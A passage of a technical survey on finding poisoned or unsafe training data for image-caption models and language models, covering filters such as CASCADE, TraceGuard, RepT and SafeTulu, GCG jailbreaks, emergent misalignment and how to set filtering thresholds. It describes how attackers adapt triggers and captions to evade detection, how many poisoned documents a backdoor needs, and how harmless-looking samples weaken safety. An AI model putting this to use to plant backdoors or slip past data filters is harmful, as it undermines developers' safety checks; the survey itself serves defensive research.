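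Ironic captions are a likely source of false alarms. For example, the caption "perfect weather for a holiday" contradicts a photograph of a flooded campsite, so CASCADE gives the pair a high mismatch score. The second stage may well keep the pair, because the caption doesn't resemble those that name an attacker's target. But if the score is among the 100 highest, CASCADE deletes the pair without further checks. TraceGuard would probably find low neighbour support and a large gap, since similar photographs have captions about floods. The step that looks for shared phrases could prevent a false alarm, unless many people use the same joke. Neither paper reports separate results for irony, so these are only predictions from how the methods work.

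Stock phrases such as "isolated on a white background" cause less trouble for a mismatch score, because they are often true descriptions of the image. They are harder for TraceGuard, which ignores only phrases that are common throughout the dataset. A phrase used by a single photo agency might appear in only 0.3% of captions and be concentrated in one kind of picture, and an attacker's target phrase can follow exactly the same pattern. This may partly explain why mixing sources increases the false positive rate, although Li and colleagues did not test this.

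CASCADE's formula can give correct captions of rare subjects a high mismatch score. It uses the absolute difference between the two similarities, so a caption that fits the image better than the generated one also raises the score. The captioning network was trained on COCO, which mostly shows everyday scenes. For a deep-sea animal, it might produce a caption with a similarity of 0.18, while an expert's correct caption reaches 0.33. The mismatch score would be 0.15, nearly as high as for the deer labelled as a cat. Ignoring the difference when the supplied caption fits better would avoid this, but could let through captions written to deceive CLIP.

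TraceGuard's support gap handles such an image better than neighbour support does. If nothing in the dataset looks much like the animal, the average similarity to its nearest images might be only 0.4 and its cross-support 0.3. Support this low is suspicious, but the gap is only 0.1. The fifth list removes some of this protection, because it uses whichever measurement makes the pair look most unusual.

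### Poisoned pairs that remain plausible

The main reason to look for imbalance as well as mismatch is that poisoned pairs can look plausible, as in Shadowcast and MP-Nav. CASCADE hasn't been tested on either attack, but its two weakest results came from attacks whose poisoned pairs are harder to recognise as mismatched. To catch all the poisoned pairs, it had to flag 15.4% of clean pairs for BadCLIP and 11.5% for a clean-label attack.

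Chen, Li and colleagues also designed an attack against CASCADE. They optimised a faint trigger, limited to 8/255 per pixel value, to move CLIP's embedding of any image containing it towards the target class. The poisoned caption then seemed to fit the image. They also replaced the repeated captions with varied descriptions of the target, so that the captions no longer formed a tight group. The false positive rate needed to catch all the poison rose from 5.8% to 11.4%. The attack succeeded 78.7% of the time without a defence and 11.0% after filtering, whereas ordinary attacks succeeded 0.12% of the time after filtering. CASCADE still removed most of the threat, but the remaining success rate can be a serious problem.

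Li and colleagues let an attacker who knew TraceGuard change the images, reword the target phrases, or do both. The results depended heavily on the attack:

| Attack and change | Poison removed | Success without filtering | Success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++, original | 100% | 87.4% | 4.2% |
| BadCLIP++, four wordings | 100% | 87.3% | 9.0% |
| BadCLIP++, four wordings and altered images | 1.0% | 8.1% | 10.2% |
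| Ordinary-word trigger, original | 100% | 26.5% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary-word trigger, two wordings | 12.7% | 33.9% | 16.5% |

For BadCLIP++, hiding the poison from TraceGuard also ruined the attack, as expected from the argument about shared influence. For the backdoor with an ordinary word as its trigger, two alternative wordings hid most of the poison without noticeably weakening the attack. The success rates in the last row varied a lot between training runs, so the apparent increase from 26.5% to 33.9% may be due to chance. The drop in detection is much too large for that, so an attacker can sometimes hide these signs with little loss of attack success.

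TraceGuard can also fail when the attacker doesn't know about it. When Li and colleagues varied the share of poison in BadCLIP++, TraceGuard caught none of the poisoned pairs at any of the four rates they tested between 0% and 5%, despite removing 10% of the data each time. In the main comparison, it caught all of them at a rate that works out at about 0.3%. The number of poisoned pairs therefore can't fully explain the difference, and the clean data around them probably matter too.

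The choice of encoder matters just as much for some attacks. TraceGuard removed every poisoned BadCLIP++ pair with the default version of CLIP, but only 1% with a version that divides images into smaller patches. When BadCLIP++ shared a dataset with three other attacks, TraceGuard caught at least 90% of the poisoned pairs from each of the others but less than 1% of those from BadCLIP++. TraceGuard removes only one set of suspicious pairs, so it can find one attack and miss others.

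## Tracing a language model's unsafe answers back to its training data

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it on a very large collection of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of prompts paired with good answers. An answer can say almost anything, so a defender has no short list of classes to check for a backdoor's target. Text-only samples also have no image to compare with a caption. But a developer who has tested the model may have an example of the harm, which the earlier methods lacked. If the model has explained how to build a weapon, the developer can look for the training samples that made this answer more likely. Data attribution methods estimate how much each training sample contributed to a given behaviour.

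### From an unsafe answer to a ranking of samples

The developer first turns the failure into a query by pairing the prompt with the unsafe answer, in the same format as a training sample. The most direct test would be to delete one training sample, retrain the model and see whether the unsafe answer becomes less likely. With 5,000 samples, testing each one would take 5,000 training runs. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark of attribution methods for language models, that even approximate versions of this test need hundreds of runs.

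Most methods therefore use gradients. Let $L(q)$ be the model's loss on the query $q$, which is low when the model gives the unsafe answer a high probability. One step of gradient descent on a training sample $z$ changes the parameters $\theta$ by $-\eta\nabla L(z)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The loss on the query then becomes approximately

$$L(q)-\eta\,\langle\nabla L(q),\nabla L(z)\rangle .$$

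The basic attribution score is the dot product $\langle\nabla L(q),\nabla L(z)\rangle$. If it is positive, training on $z$ makes the unsafe answer more likely. TraceGuard used a similar product to explain why poisoned pairs have something in common, but couldn't compute it without an example of the attacker's output. Here the query $q$ provides that example, so the product can be computed.

Suppose a model has only two parameters and the query's gradient is $(2,1)$. The table scores three training samples.

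| Sample | Gradient | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 1.00 |
| B | (4, −3) | 5 | 0.45 |
| C | (−1, 1) | −1 | −0.32 |

With a step size of 0.01, training on A lowers the loss on the unsafe answer by about 0.025, training on B lowers it by 0.05, and training on C raises it by 0.01. The dot product therefore ranks B first. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of the two gradients and ranks A first, because A's gradient points in exactly the same direction as the query's.

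B has the higher dot product only because its gradient is about 4.5 times as long as A's. In a language model, a gradient may be long just because the answer is short. The loss is an average over the answer's tokens, and a short answer has fewer token gradients to cancel one another. The dot product can therefore rank short answers highly regardless of what the model learns from them. In the tests of unsafe data by Jiao and colleagues, methods based on cosine similarity consistently beat those based on dot products. Cosine similarity doesn't estimate the change in loss, but developers don't need that estimate if they only want to know which examples to delete first.

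Influence functions, an older and more exact approach, also correct for the curvature of the loss. The score becomes $\nabla L(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$, where $H$ is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The factor $H^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions in which moving the parameters would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the training data. For a model with billions of parameters, $H$ is far too large to compute, so researchers approximate it or leave it out.

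### RepT: comparing internal features

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, a different team from TraceGuard's, argue that parameter gradients are too noisy for this purpose, because they spread the effect of one sample thinly over billions of numbers. Their method, RepT, uses hidden states instead. A hidden state is the list of numbers that represents a token at one layer of the model. RepT has three steps:

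1. Choose the layer whose hidden states differ most from those of the layer before it, or the last layer if no layer stands out.
2. For the query and for every training sample, take the hidden state of the prompt's last token. Join it to the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state of the answer's first token.
3. Rank the training samples by the cosine similarity between their joined lists and the query's.

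The first half of the list summarises the prompt, and the second half describes how the model's internal state would have to change for it to begin this answer.

Li and colleagues tested RepT on 4,750 clean samples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, mixed with 250 harmful samples. They fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters using LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the whole network. The models gave unsafe answers to between 0.5% and 11.4% of 1,000 new harmful requests after fine-tuning on clean data alone, and to at least 99.2% after fine-tuning on the mixture.

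The researchers then used the new requests as queries. On average, between 96.6% and 99.2% of the 250 highest-ranked samples were harmful. Since the data contained exactly 250 harmful samples, this is also the true positive rate of removing the top 250. For Llama 2, the rate was 98.8%, so a developer would remove 247 harmful samples and three of the 4,750 clean ones. LESS, the strongest gradient method in the comparison, scored between 24.0% and 29.2%, while chance would give 5%. It did much better at the very top of its ranking, where at least 90% of the first ten samples were harmful.

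RepT also takes less computation. It needed 0.37 hours for Llama 2 with LoRA, compared with 0.56 for LESS and 20 for influence functions. With full-parameter fine-tuning, RepT took 0.43 hours and LESS took 140.

The same approach can find false statements that nobody planted to cause harm. Li and colleagues mixed 900 clean samples with 100 that gave the symbol for silver as "Na", which is the symbol for sodium. When a model repeated the error, between 93.9% and 98.0% of the 100 highest-ranked samples were false. RepT can also compare gradients token by token, and it identified "Na" in a training answer about Roman coins.

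In the test with harmful requests, a method could score well just by recognising that a request was harmful, without measuring which samples had changed the model. This is because the harmful samples and the queries came from the same collection, and the clean samples were ordinary instructions about other things.

### Refusals that resemble unsafe answers

Real fine-tuning sets often also contain harmful requests paired with refusals, which developers include to teach safe behaviour. Deleting those samples could make the model less safe. Jiao and colleagues therefore tested attribution with and without these refusal samples in the clean data. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe samples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and used other unsafe samples from the same sources as queries.

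Their score is the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are unsafe, recall is the true positive rate, and the area averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 1. Unsafe samples are so rare here that a random ranking scores less than 0.01. The table gives results for attribution with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and then for two safety classifiers, which are models trained to judge whether a text is harmful.

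| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of hidden states | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |

Comparing hidden states works almost perfectly and beats both classifiers when the data contains no refusals. Adding refusals drops its performance well below that of the classifiers, which hardly changes. Many of the samples that attribution wrongly ranked highest were refusals. A refusal and an unsafe answer may follow nearly the same request, so much of the model's computation is the same for both.

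This makes RepT's near-perfect scores less convincing as evidence of causation, because half of its comparison uses the hidden state of the prompt. The other half uses the start of the answer, where "Sure" and "I'm sorry" differ, so RepT may handle refusals better than a comparison of hidden states alone, but Jiao and colleagues did not include it in the benchmark.

*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* addresses another source of confusion, the neutral tokens in unsafe texts. These tokens, such as common words and harmless facts, make an unsafe text's representation resemble those of many safe texts. The paper's method, DRA, reduces their effect in both the queries and the training samples.

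A small example shows why this could help. Suppose a neutral token has the representation $(1,0)$, an unsafe token has $(0,1)$, and a text's representation is the average of its tokens. A query with eight neutral tokens and two unsafe ones then has the representation $(0.8,0.2)$. Its cosine similarity is 0.97 to a text with only neutral tokens and 0.86 to a text in which half the tokens are unsafe, so the harmless text ranks higher. If we remove the neutral tokens from the query, its representation becomes $(0,1)$, and the similarity falls to 0 for the harmless text and 0.71 for the half-unsafe one.

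DRA's developers report that it significantly improves attribution for jailbreak data and gender bias, and that it beats the best existing detectors, most of which are safety classifiers. WildGuard's lead in the test with refusals shows that such a result can depend on what else is in the training set. A classifier also needs no query, and it is the obvious first choice when the unsafe samples are openly unsafe. The case for attribution therefore depends on how well it finds unsafe samples that look harmless.

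### Harmless-looking samples that weaken safety

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when nobody has poisoned the data and every sample is harmless. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which He and colleagues used gradients to pick 100 harmless samples from an ordinary instruction-tuning dataset. Fine-tuning on those samples raised the attack success rate to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random samples. Many of the selected samples were lists or mathematics questions, which contain nothing for a safety classifier to flag.

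He et al. scored each sample by the dot product of its gradient with the gradient of harmful answers, minus the dot product with the gradient of safe answers to the same requests. The subtraction should keep refusals from being flagged just because they respond to harmful requests. Suppose the harmful answers have the gradient $(2,1)$ and the safe ones $(2,-1)$, where the first number reflects the request and the second the answer. A refusal with the gradient $(3,-1)$ has a high dot product of 5 with the harmful answers, but 7 with the safe ones, so it scores $5-7=-2$. An unsafe sample with the gradient $(3,1)$ scores $7-5=2$.

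Reddy and colleagues wanted to apply attribution to a full fine-tuning set of about a million samples, where storing complete gradients is impossible. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, simplifies an earlier one called LoRIF. For each of the layers it uses, it compresses the gradient into a 32 × 32 grid by random projection, which roughly preserves dot products. It then approximates the grid by the product of a column $u$ and a row $v$, so it stores 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. The score for a training sample and a query is

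$$s(z,q)=\sum_{\ell}\big(u_\ell^z\cdot u_\ell^q\big)\big(v_\ell^z\cdot v_\ell^q\big),$$

where $\ell$ runs over the layers. This equals the dot product of the two approximated gradients, without the need to rebuild either grid. With two numbers in each part, $u=(1,2)$ and $v=(3,0)$ for the sample and $u=(2,1)$ and $v=(1,1)$ for the query give $4\times3=12$. Multiplying out both grids and comparing them entry by entry gives 12 as well.

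SimpleLoRIF also leaves out LoRIF's curvature correction and computes gradients only for the model's last four blocks of layers, which cut the running time by 91.5%. In a mathematics test, its scores predicted which questions a model would newly answer correctly after training, with an AUROC of 0.684. Using only two blocks gave 0.65, and using six or eight added little. The four-block version therefore still predicts one sample's effect fairly weakly, and its usefulness depends on removing many samples whose effects add up.

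### SafeTulu

Reddy and colleagues applied SimpleLoRIF to Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning set with 939,343 samples. They used the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 as the proxy model, and processing the whole set took 61 minutes on eight H100 processors. The queries were 43,469 prompts with unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, a safety-training dataset. They grouped the queries into clusters and compared each training sample with the cluster averages instead of a single average of all the queries. They then removed the 20% of samples most similar to the unsafe answers, about 188,000, and called the remainder SafeTulu.

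They fine-tuned four models on SafeTulu and tested them with two kinds of attack. One, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds 20 exclamation marks to a harmful request and changes them one by one to make the model more likely to comply. At each of 500 steps, it uses the model's gradients to shortlist replacements and tries 512 of them, so it may test 256,000 strings per request. The resulting prompts are adversarial examples in the strict sense. The table shows how often GCG succeeded, averaged over three training runs.

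| Fine-tuning data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| 20% removed at random | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| 20% removed by a language-model judge | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| 20% removed by He and colleagues' method | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

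According to the abstract, SafeTulu reduces the attack success rate "by up to 22%", which is a relative reduction. For Qwen, the rate fell from 47.7% to 37.0%, a drop of 10.7 percentage points, or 22% of the original rate. The reductions for the small Llama and Olmo models were 7.7 and 7.0 points. The larger Llama model had a bigger relative reduction, 40%, but only a 4.7-point drop, and random removal accounts for two of those points.

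SafeTulu did better than the other filters on all four models, and its gains on the three small ones are larger than variation between training runs would explain. The attack still works on more than a third of requests for Qwen and Olmo. The gain also depends on how much data is removed, since removing 40% left the small Llama model slightly easier to attack than before.

The second attack, ActorBreaker, uses another language model to lead the conversation towards a harmful request over several turns, without optimising any text against the target's gradients. Its success rate fell by 3.0 to 6.7 points. Qwen again had the largest drop, but this figure is uncertain because the results for the original Qwen models varied so much between runs.

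The filter did little damage to the models' other abilities. On six tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming, medicine and following instructions, the small Llama model's scores changed by less than one point each, and the Olmo model's by at most 1.5. Qwen's scores rose by 2.4 to 8.9 points, but removing random samples had a similar effect on most tests, so the choice of samples was probably not the main reason. The share of harmless requests that the models refused fell for three models and rose by 1.6 points for Olmo, so the models did not become safer just by refusing more often.

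### What SafeTulu leaves out

SimpleLoRIF removed 39.4% and 41.0% of two subsets designed for safety training. One of the removed samples is a plain refusal to help someone trade illegal pornography. SimpleLoRIF seems to flag some refusals as unsafe, as the methods in *DATE-LM* did, but the models still became harder to attack. The language-model judge removed similar shares of both subsets, 32.8% and 44.3%, with little benefit. SimpleLoRIF's advantage must therefore come from the other data it removed, or from which safety samples it removed.

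Some of the other removals are surprising. In one mathematics subset, where a model writes and runs code to solve problems, samples with a Python error message were removed 1.71 times as often as the subset's average. In a subset of tasks written for imagined users, simple requests to "write a Python function" were removed 1.74 times as often as average, and problems involving calculus about half as often. Reddy and colleagues suggest that short, direct tasks may teach a general habit of immediate compliance. They found these patterns by comparing word frequencies, so the patterns may be unrelated to why the models became safer. Testing whether the error messages matter would require removing only the samples that contain them and retraining.

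Most of these samples are neither poisoned nor mislabelled, but a model trained on them may still be easier to attack.

### Insecure code and harmful advice

Attribution is harder when the training data and the bad behaviour concern different subjects. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models then gave malicious advice on questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. A search for training samples that resemble the bad advice would find nothing, because the fine-tuning samples contain only code.

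Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients can be used to trace harmful answers back to training data. They collected harmful answers from two models fine-tuned on insecure code, then scored 6,000 samples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched samples of secure code by their average gradient similarity to these answers. The scores distinguished insecure from secure code with an AUROC of 0.865 for Mistral but only 0.604 for Qwen.

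The signal depends on the model already giving harmful answers. With the original Mistral model, before fine-tuning on the insecure code, the AUROC was 0.431, slightly worse than chance. With the original Qwen model it was 0.552, so fine-tuning explains only about half of Qwen's small advantage over chance. Because screening the code with an original model would reveal almost nothing, a developer would have to train a proxy model on the code, notice the harmful answers and trace them back to the training data.

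The signal doesn't always transfer between models either. The AUROC fell only to 0.832 when the fine-tuned Mistral model processed Qwen's harmful answers, but it fell to 0.247 when the fine-tuned Qwen model processed Mistral's, so secure code looked more suspicious than insecure code in about three out of four comparisons. A developer who used another model's harmful answers as queries might delete the secure half of the data.

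This seems to conflict with SafeTulu, where data chosen with a small Qwen model with no special fine-tuning also helped Llama and Olmo. Reddy and colleagues think the link between insecure code and unrelated harm is less direct, and so more specific to each model. Larger proxies aren't reliably better. Among Qwen models with no special fine-tuning, AUROC rose from 0.507 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.590 at 14 billion, then fell to 0.552 at 32 billion.

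### Attack prompts as queries and as tests

A developer can pair attack prompts with the model's answers and use the pairs as queries to select training data for removal, or can save the prompts to test the retrained model. Using the same prompts for both would make the filter look better than it is, because it might remove only the samples that caused those particular failures.

SafeTulu uses attack prompts only as tests. Its queries are unsafe answers from an existing collection, not necessarily ones the tested models produced. The filter therefore had no information about the optimised prompts, which makes the GCG results stronger evidence. RepT uses attack prompts as queries, but they are mostly of the simplest kind, direct harmful requests and altered versions of them. Some of the queries in *DATE-LM* come from JailbreakBench, a collection for testing attacks that also supplies harmful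 requests for SafeTulu's tests. None of the three studies separately reports how well attribution works when a query contains an optimised string like those from GCG.

Such a string could make a poor query. GCG tailors it to one model, and it usually looks like gibberish to a person. RepT summarises the prompt by the hidden state of its last token, which would come at or just after the end of the gibberish, so it might rank strange-looking training samples highly. A developer could avoid this by using GCG to find an unsafe answer, then deleting the optimised string and using the plain request and the answer as the query. That would direct the search towards samples that teach the model to comply. It would probably not explain why the string worked, which may not be due to any small set of samples.

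*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* depends less on individual failures. It finds the layers of a model that matter most for safety and uses their hidden states to detect samples that would make the model less safe, including ones that look harmless. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* looks for both unsafe behaviour and the training data that caused it. Its probes are simple detectors that read a model's internal features; they are not test examples. Goodfire studied OLMo 2 7B during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The model began to comply with certain harmful requests that it had previously refused. Removing the samples that the probes flagged and retraining the model significantly reduced this compliance.

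### Backdoors that no evaluator has triggered

RepT was almost perfect at finding backdoor samples. Li and colleagues took 5,000 Alpaca samples, added the trigger "TY" to the start of 250 prompts and changed the sentiment of their answers. For queries containing the trigger, at least 99.7% of RepT's 250 highest-ranked samples were poisoned. The figure for LESS was between 4.9% and 7.7%, about the same as chance.

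But each query began with the trigger, "TY". A developer who hasn't discovered the trigger won't see the bad answer, and a normal answer is no use as a query. The experiment shows that RepT can find the poisoned samples after someone has seen the backdoor produce a bad answer, but not that it can reveal a hidden backdoor.

The developer could instead guess the behaviour and write an example of it, such as an ordinary question with a hostile answer. TraceGuard's derivation, which multiplies input similarity by output-gradient similarity, suggests why this might work. For example, a query with the trigger might have a similarity of 0.9 to a poisoned sample on both measures, for a score of 0.81. Without the trigger, the input similarity might fall to 0.4 and the score to 0.36. A clean sample with a more similar prompt but a friendly answer might have an input similarity of 0.6 and an output-gradient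 similarity of 0.1, for a score of 0.06, so the poisoned sample would still score higher. SafeTulu's general collection of unsafe answers might catch some backdoors in this way. It would be much less likely to catch one that makes the model recommend a particular company, because nothing in the collection resembles that answer. None of these studies tested a query without the trigger.

Reddy and colleagues mention two gradient filters that need no example of the bad answer, GraCeFul (2025) and GradSentry (2026). Both screen fine-tuning data for backdoors with an explicit trigger and a fixed response. GradSentry scores each sample by the spectral entropy of its gradient, which measures how evenly the gradient's strength is spread over independent directions. Insecure code has neither a trigger nor a fixed response, so Reddy and colleagues doubt that such filters suit it.

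Searching for the trigger itself is harder in a language model than in an image classifier, where a defender can try each class as the target and adjust pixels gradually. Text can only change by whole tokens, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{15}$ three-token triggers. The defender would also have to guess what the trigger makes the model say. A search like GCG uses gradients to narrow down the options, but the gradients may give little guidance until most of the trigger is in place.

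Finding a string that works wouldn't prove there was a backdoor either. GCG succeeded on 38% to 48% of requests for the three small models trained on the full Tulu 3 set, in which nobody had deliberately planted a backdoor. A short string that drew the same odd answer to many unrelated requests would be better evidence, for the same reason that a small pattern affecting many images is suspicious.

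Developers can also create something like a trigger by accident. OLMo 2 refused some harmful requests but complied with them when the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. An evaluator who tested only the plain requests would have had no unsafe answer to trace.

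## From suspicion scores to a filtered training set

The methods described so far give each training sample a score or a flag, which the defender then has to act on. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual sequence for wrong labels. The defender scores every sample, chooses a threshold to split the data into trusted and untrusted parts, deletes or corrects the untrusted part, and trains the final model on the resulting dataset. With poisoned data, the defender also wants to know how often the attack still works on the retrained model.

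Researchers can measure this because they planted the attack themselves. A real defender usually doesn't know the trigger and can measure only accuracy.

### Why most of the removed samples are clean

Suppose a training set has a million samples, of which 1,000 are poisoned, and a filter has a true positive rate of 98.4% and a false positive rate of 5.4%. These are TraceGuard's average rates on captioned images, used here only for illustration. The filter removes 984 of the poisoned samples and 53,946 of the 999,000 clean ones. Less than 2% of the removed samples are poisoned, and 16 poisoned samples remain in the training set.

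In general, if a share $\pi$ of the data is poisoned, the share of poison among the removed samples is

$$\frac{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}},$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The table applies the same two rates to a million samples with different amounts of poison.

| Share poisoned | Poisoned samples removed | Clean samples removed | Poison among removed samples | Poisoned samples left |
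|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98,400 | 48,600 | 66.9% | 1,600 |
| 1% | 9,840 | 53,460 | 15.5% | 160 |
| 0.1% | 984 | 53,946 | 1.8% | 16 |
| 0.01% | 98 | 53,995 | 0.2% | 2 |

Many experiments on backdoor detection poison 5% or 10% of the data, which makes a filter look far more precise than it would be against an attacker who poisons less. If only 0.1% of the data were poisoned, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the removed samples to be poisoned.

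Using a second detector and removing only the samples that both flag could reduce the number of clean samples lost. If the second detector had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, that number would fall from 53,946 to about 2,900, but the number of poisoned samples left would double to about 32. In practice, the gain would probably be smaller, because two detectors often flag the same unusual samples.

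### How many poisoned samples an attack needs

Whether 16 remaining samples matter depends on the attack. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study from October 2025, suggests that the absolute number of poisoned samples can matter more than their share of the training set. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained language models from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

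Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger `<SUDO>` and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared, and the researchers measured success by how unpredictable the output became. They tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents. The attack was unreliable with 100 but worked at every model size with 250, which made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

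Gibberish is unusually simple to teach and obvious to anyone who sees it. The pretraining result doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model to write subtly insecure code, or that such a backdoor would survive later safety training. The study found a similar dependence on the absolute number of poisoned examples for other backdoors planted during fine-tuning, but it didn't test pretraining on models as large as the largest current ones.

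If an attack needs 250 surviving documents, a filter that leaves 16 would stop it. The attacker would need to plant about 15,600 documents for 250 to get past a filter that catches 98.4% of them. This assumes that the filter misses the same share of poisoned documents whatever the attacker does, but it may miss nearly all of them in some attacks.

Other attacks need far fewer samples. Narcissus worked with 25 poisoned images among 50,000. Lin and colleagues planted a backdoor with 18 patched images in the version of MNIST where zeros outnumbered each other digit 200 to one, and the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. That dataset had only about 6,300 images, so the 18 were 0.3% of it, and the model already tended to predict zero. Still, missing 16 samples is not safe for every model.

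### Setting the threshold

The simplest rule is to remove a fixed share of the data, as Reddy and colleagues did when they removed 20% of Tulu 3. The defender knows in advance how much data will be lost, but the share doesn't depend on how much of the data is bad. If 3% of the samples are poisoned and the defender removes 1%, at least two-thirds of the poison stays. If none are poisoned, the defender still loses 1% of the data, with no benefit.

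A defender can also look for a natural break in the scores, for example by fitting two overlapping bell curves and removing the samples that belong to the suspicious one. This needs no trusted data, but fitting two curves always produces two groups, even on a clean dataset, so the defender also needs to test whether the groups are far enough apart.

A defender can also add some samples that are known to be bad and see what scores they get. George and colleagues discuss this for the method that assigns random samples to an invented class, and point out that it assumes the planted errors resemble the real ones. A defender could likewise plant a known backdoor in a copy of the data and count how many of the poisoned samples the filter catches, but a real attacker might use a very different trigger.

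The last common approach is to try several thresholds, train a model after each, and keep the one that does best on a validation set of samples left out of training. George and colleagues tested this on 19 text and table datasets. The labels came from automatic rules, such as one that marks a film review as positive if it contains the word "pleasant", and between 3% and 50% of the labels were wrong. They tried removing 0% to 90% of the data in steps of 10%, and trained about three million models in all.

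Filtering usually improved the final model when the validation labels were correct. When they came from the same faulty rules as the training labels, the procedure most often chose a threshold of zero, which means no filtering, and the resulting models tended to be worse than those trained on everything. The best threshold was usually higher than the one the procedure chose.

This happens because the rules label a negative review that says "far from pleasant" as "positive" in both the training and the validation set. A model that has learnt the mistake then scores well, and a filter that removes such reviews seems to do harm. George and colleagues conclude that filtering needs clean validation data, and they ask whether training on those clean samples directly would be better than using them to choose a threshold.

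Backdoors make the filtering threshold harder to choose because they don't affect accuracy on clean samples, so a defender can't tell whether the threshold is strict enough even with a perfectly clean validation set. A defender who tuned the threshold for accuracy alone might well decide not to filter, since every deletion would seem to lower accuracy slightly and bring no benefit.

### What RPP guarantees

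Statistical guarantees offer a way to set the threshold without trying many of them. RPP, the detector that measures how far a model's probabilities move under random noise, comes with two. The first concerns false positives. If the defender has $n$ trusted samples and chooses a target $\alpha$, then

$$\Pr[\text{a clean sample is flagged}]\le\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

With 100 trusted samples and a target of 5%, the actual probability is 6 in 101, or 5.9%, just under the bound of 6.0%. The bound can't go below $1/(n+1)$ unless the defender flags nothing. A false positive rate of 0.1%, which would make half of the removals correct in the earlier example, therefore requires at least 999 trusted samples.

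The 5.9% is an average over all the trusted sets the defender might have drawn. With 100 trusted samples, the true rate varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points, so a rate of 8% would not be unusual. With 1,000 samples, the standard deviation is about 0.7 points.

The bound also holds only if clean training samples behave like the trusted ones. On held-out clean images from CIFAR-10, false positive rates stayed below the bound. In the main tests with 100 trusted images and a patch trigger, they ranged from 5.9% to 29.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 2.0% to 31.2% on part of Tiny ImageNet, depending on how unbalanced the classes were. When Lin and colleagues used trusted sets with the same mix of classes as the training data, the highest rates for the patch trigger fell to 12.4% on CIFAR-10 and 4.7% on Tiny ImageNet, but rates for other triggers on CIFAR-10 still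 reached 23.0%. The 6% bound therefore doesn't reliably predict how many clean training samples RPP will remove.

Memorisation by the proxy may be part of the reason, but the evidence is weak. When Lin and colleagues trained the proxy for 100 epochs instead of 20 on balanced CIFAR-10 data, the false positive rate fell from 9.8% to 4.5%.

The second guarantee, which is the reason they call RPP "certified", concerns poisoned samples. Let $\|\delta\|_2$ be the size of the trigger and $\sigma$ the strength of the noise. Lin and colleagues state that RPP will detect a poisoned sample if

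$$\|\delta\|_2\ge R=\sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p-\zeta)-\Phi^{-1}(\bar p_t)\big).$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the proxy gives the attacker's class for the image with the trigger, and $\bar p_t$ is an upper limit on how often it gives that class for noisy copies of the image without the trigger. $\zeta$ is an upper limit on the poisoned sample's score, with the detection threshold used as its estimate. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. With $\sigma=1$, $p=0.99$, $\zeta=0.3$ and $\bar p_t=0.05$, the smallest certified trigger has size $0.50+1.64$, or about 2.14.

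The result assumes that Gaussian noise always lowers the probability of the attacker's class, which was true for at least 99.6% of the triggered images tested. It also assumes that the proxy has learnt the backdoor, that the trusted samples are clean, and that there is only one trigger and one target class.

Even under these assumptions, the printed proof seems to show only that every poisoned sample RPP detects has a large enough trigger, not that RPP detects every poisoned sample with a large enough trigger. The proof starts from a poisoned sample whose score is *at most* $\zeta$, with $\zeta$ set to the detection threshold, and deduces that its trigger must be at least as large as $R$. This implies that RPP would *miss* a poisoned sample with a trigger smaller than 2.14 in the example. The formula therefore describes triggers that are too small to detect, and the support for detecting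 larger ones comes from experiments.

The experimental evidence for RPP is fairly strong. When one class in CIFAR-10 was twice as large as each of the others, RPP caught between 86.7% and 96.7% of the poisoned samples across ten attacks. When that class was 200 times as large, RPP caught only 41.5% to 83.3%, but it still caught more than any of the 12 other detectors on every attack.

### What to do with the flagged samples

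Deleting a suspicious sample discards its input even if only the label is wrong. George and colleagues describe two alternatives for mislabelled data. The first, used by Robust DivideMix, is to keep the inputs and ignore their labels. The second is to relabel or down-weight each untrusted sample according to how reliable it seems.

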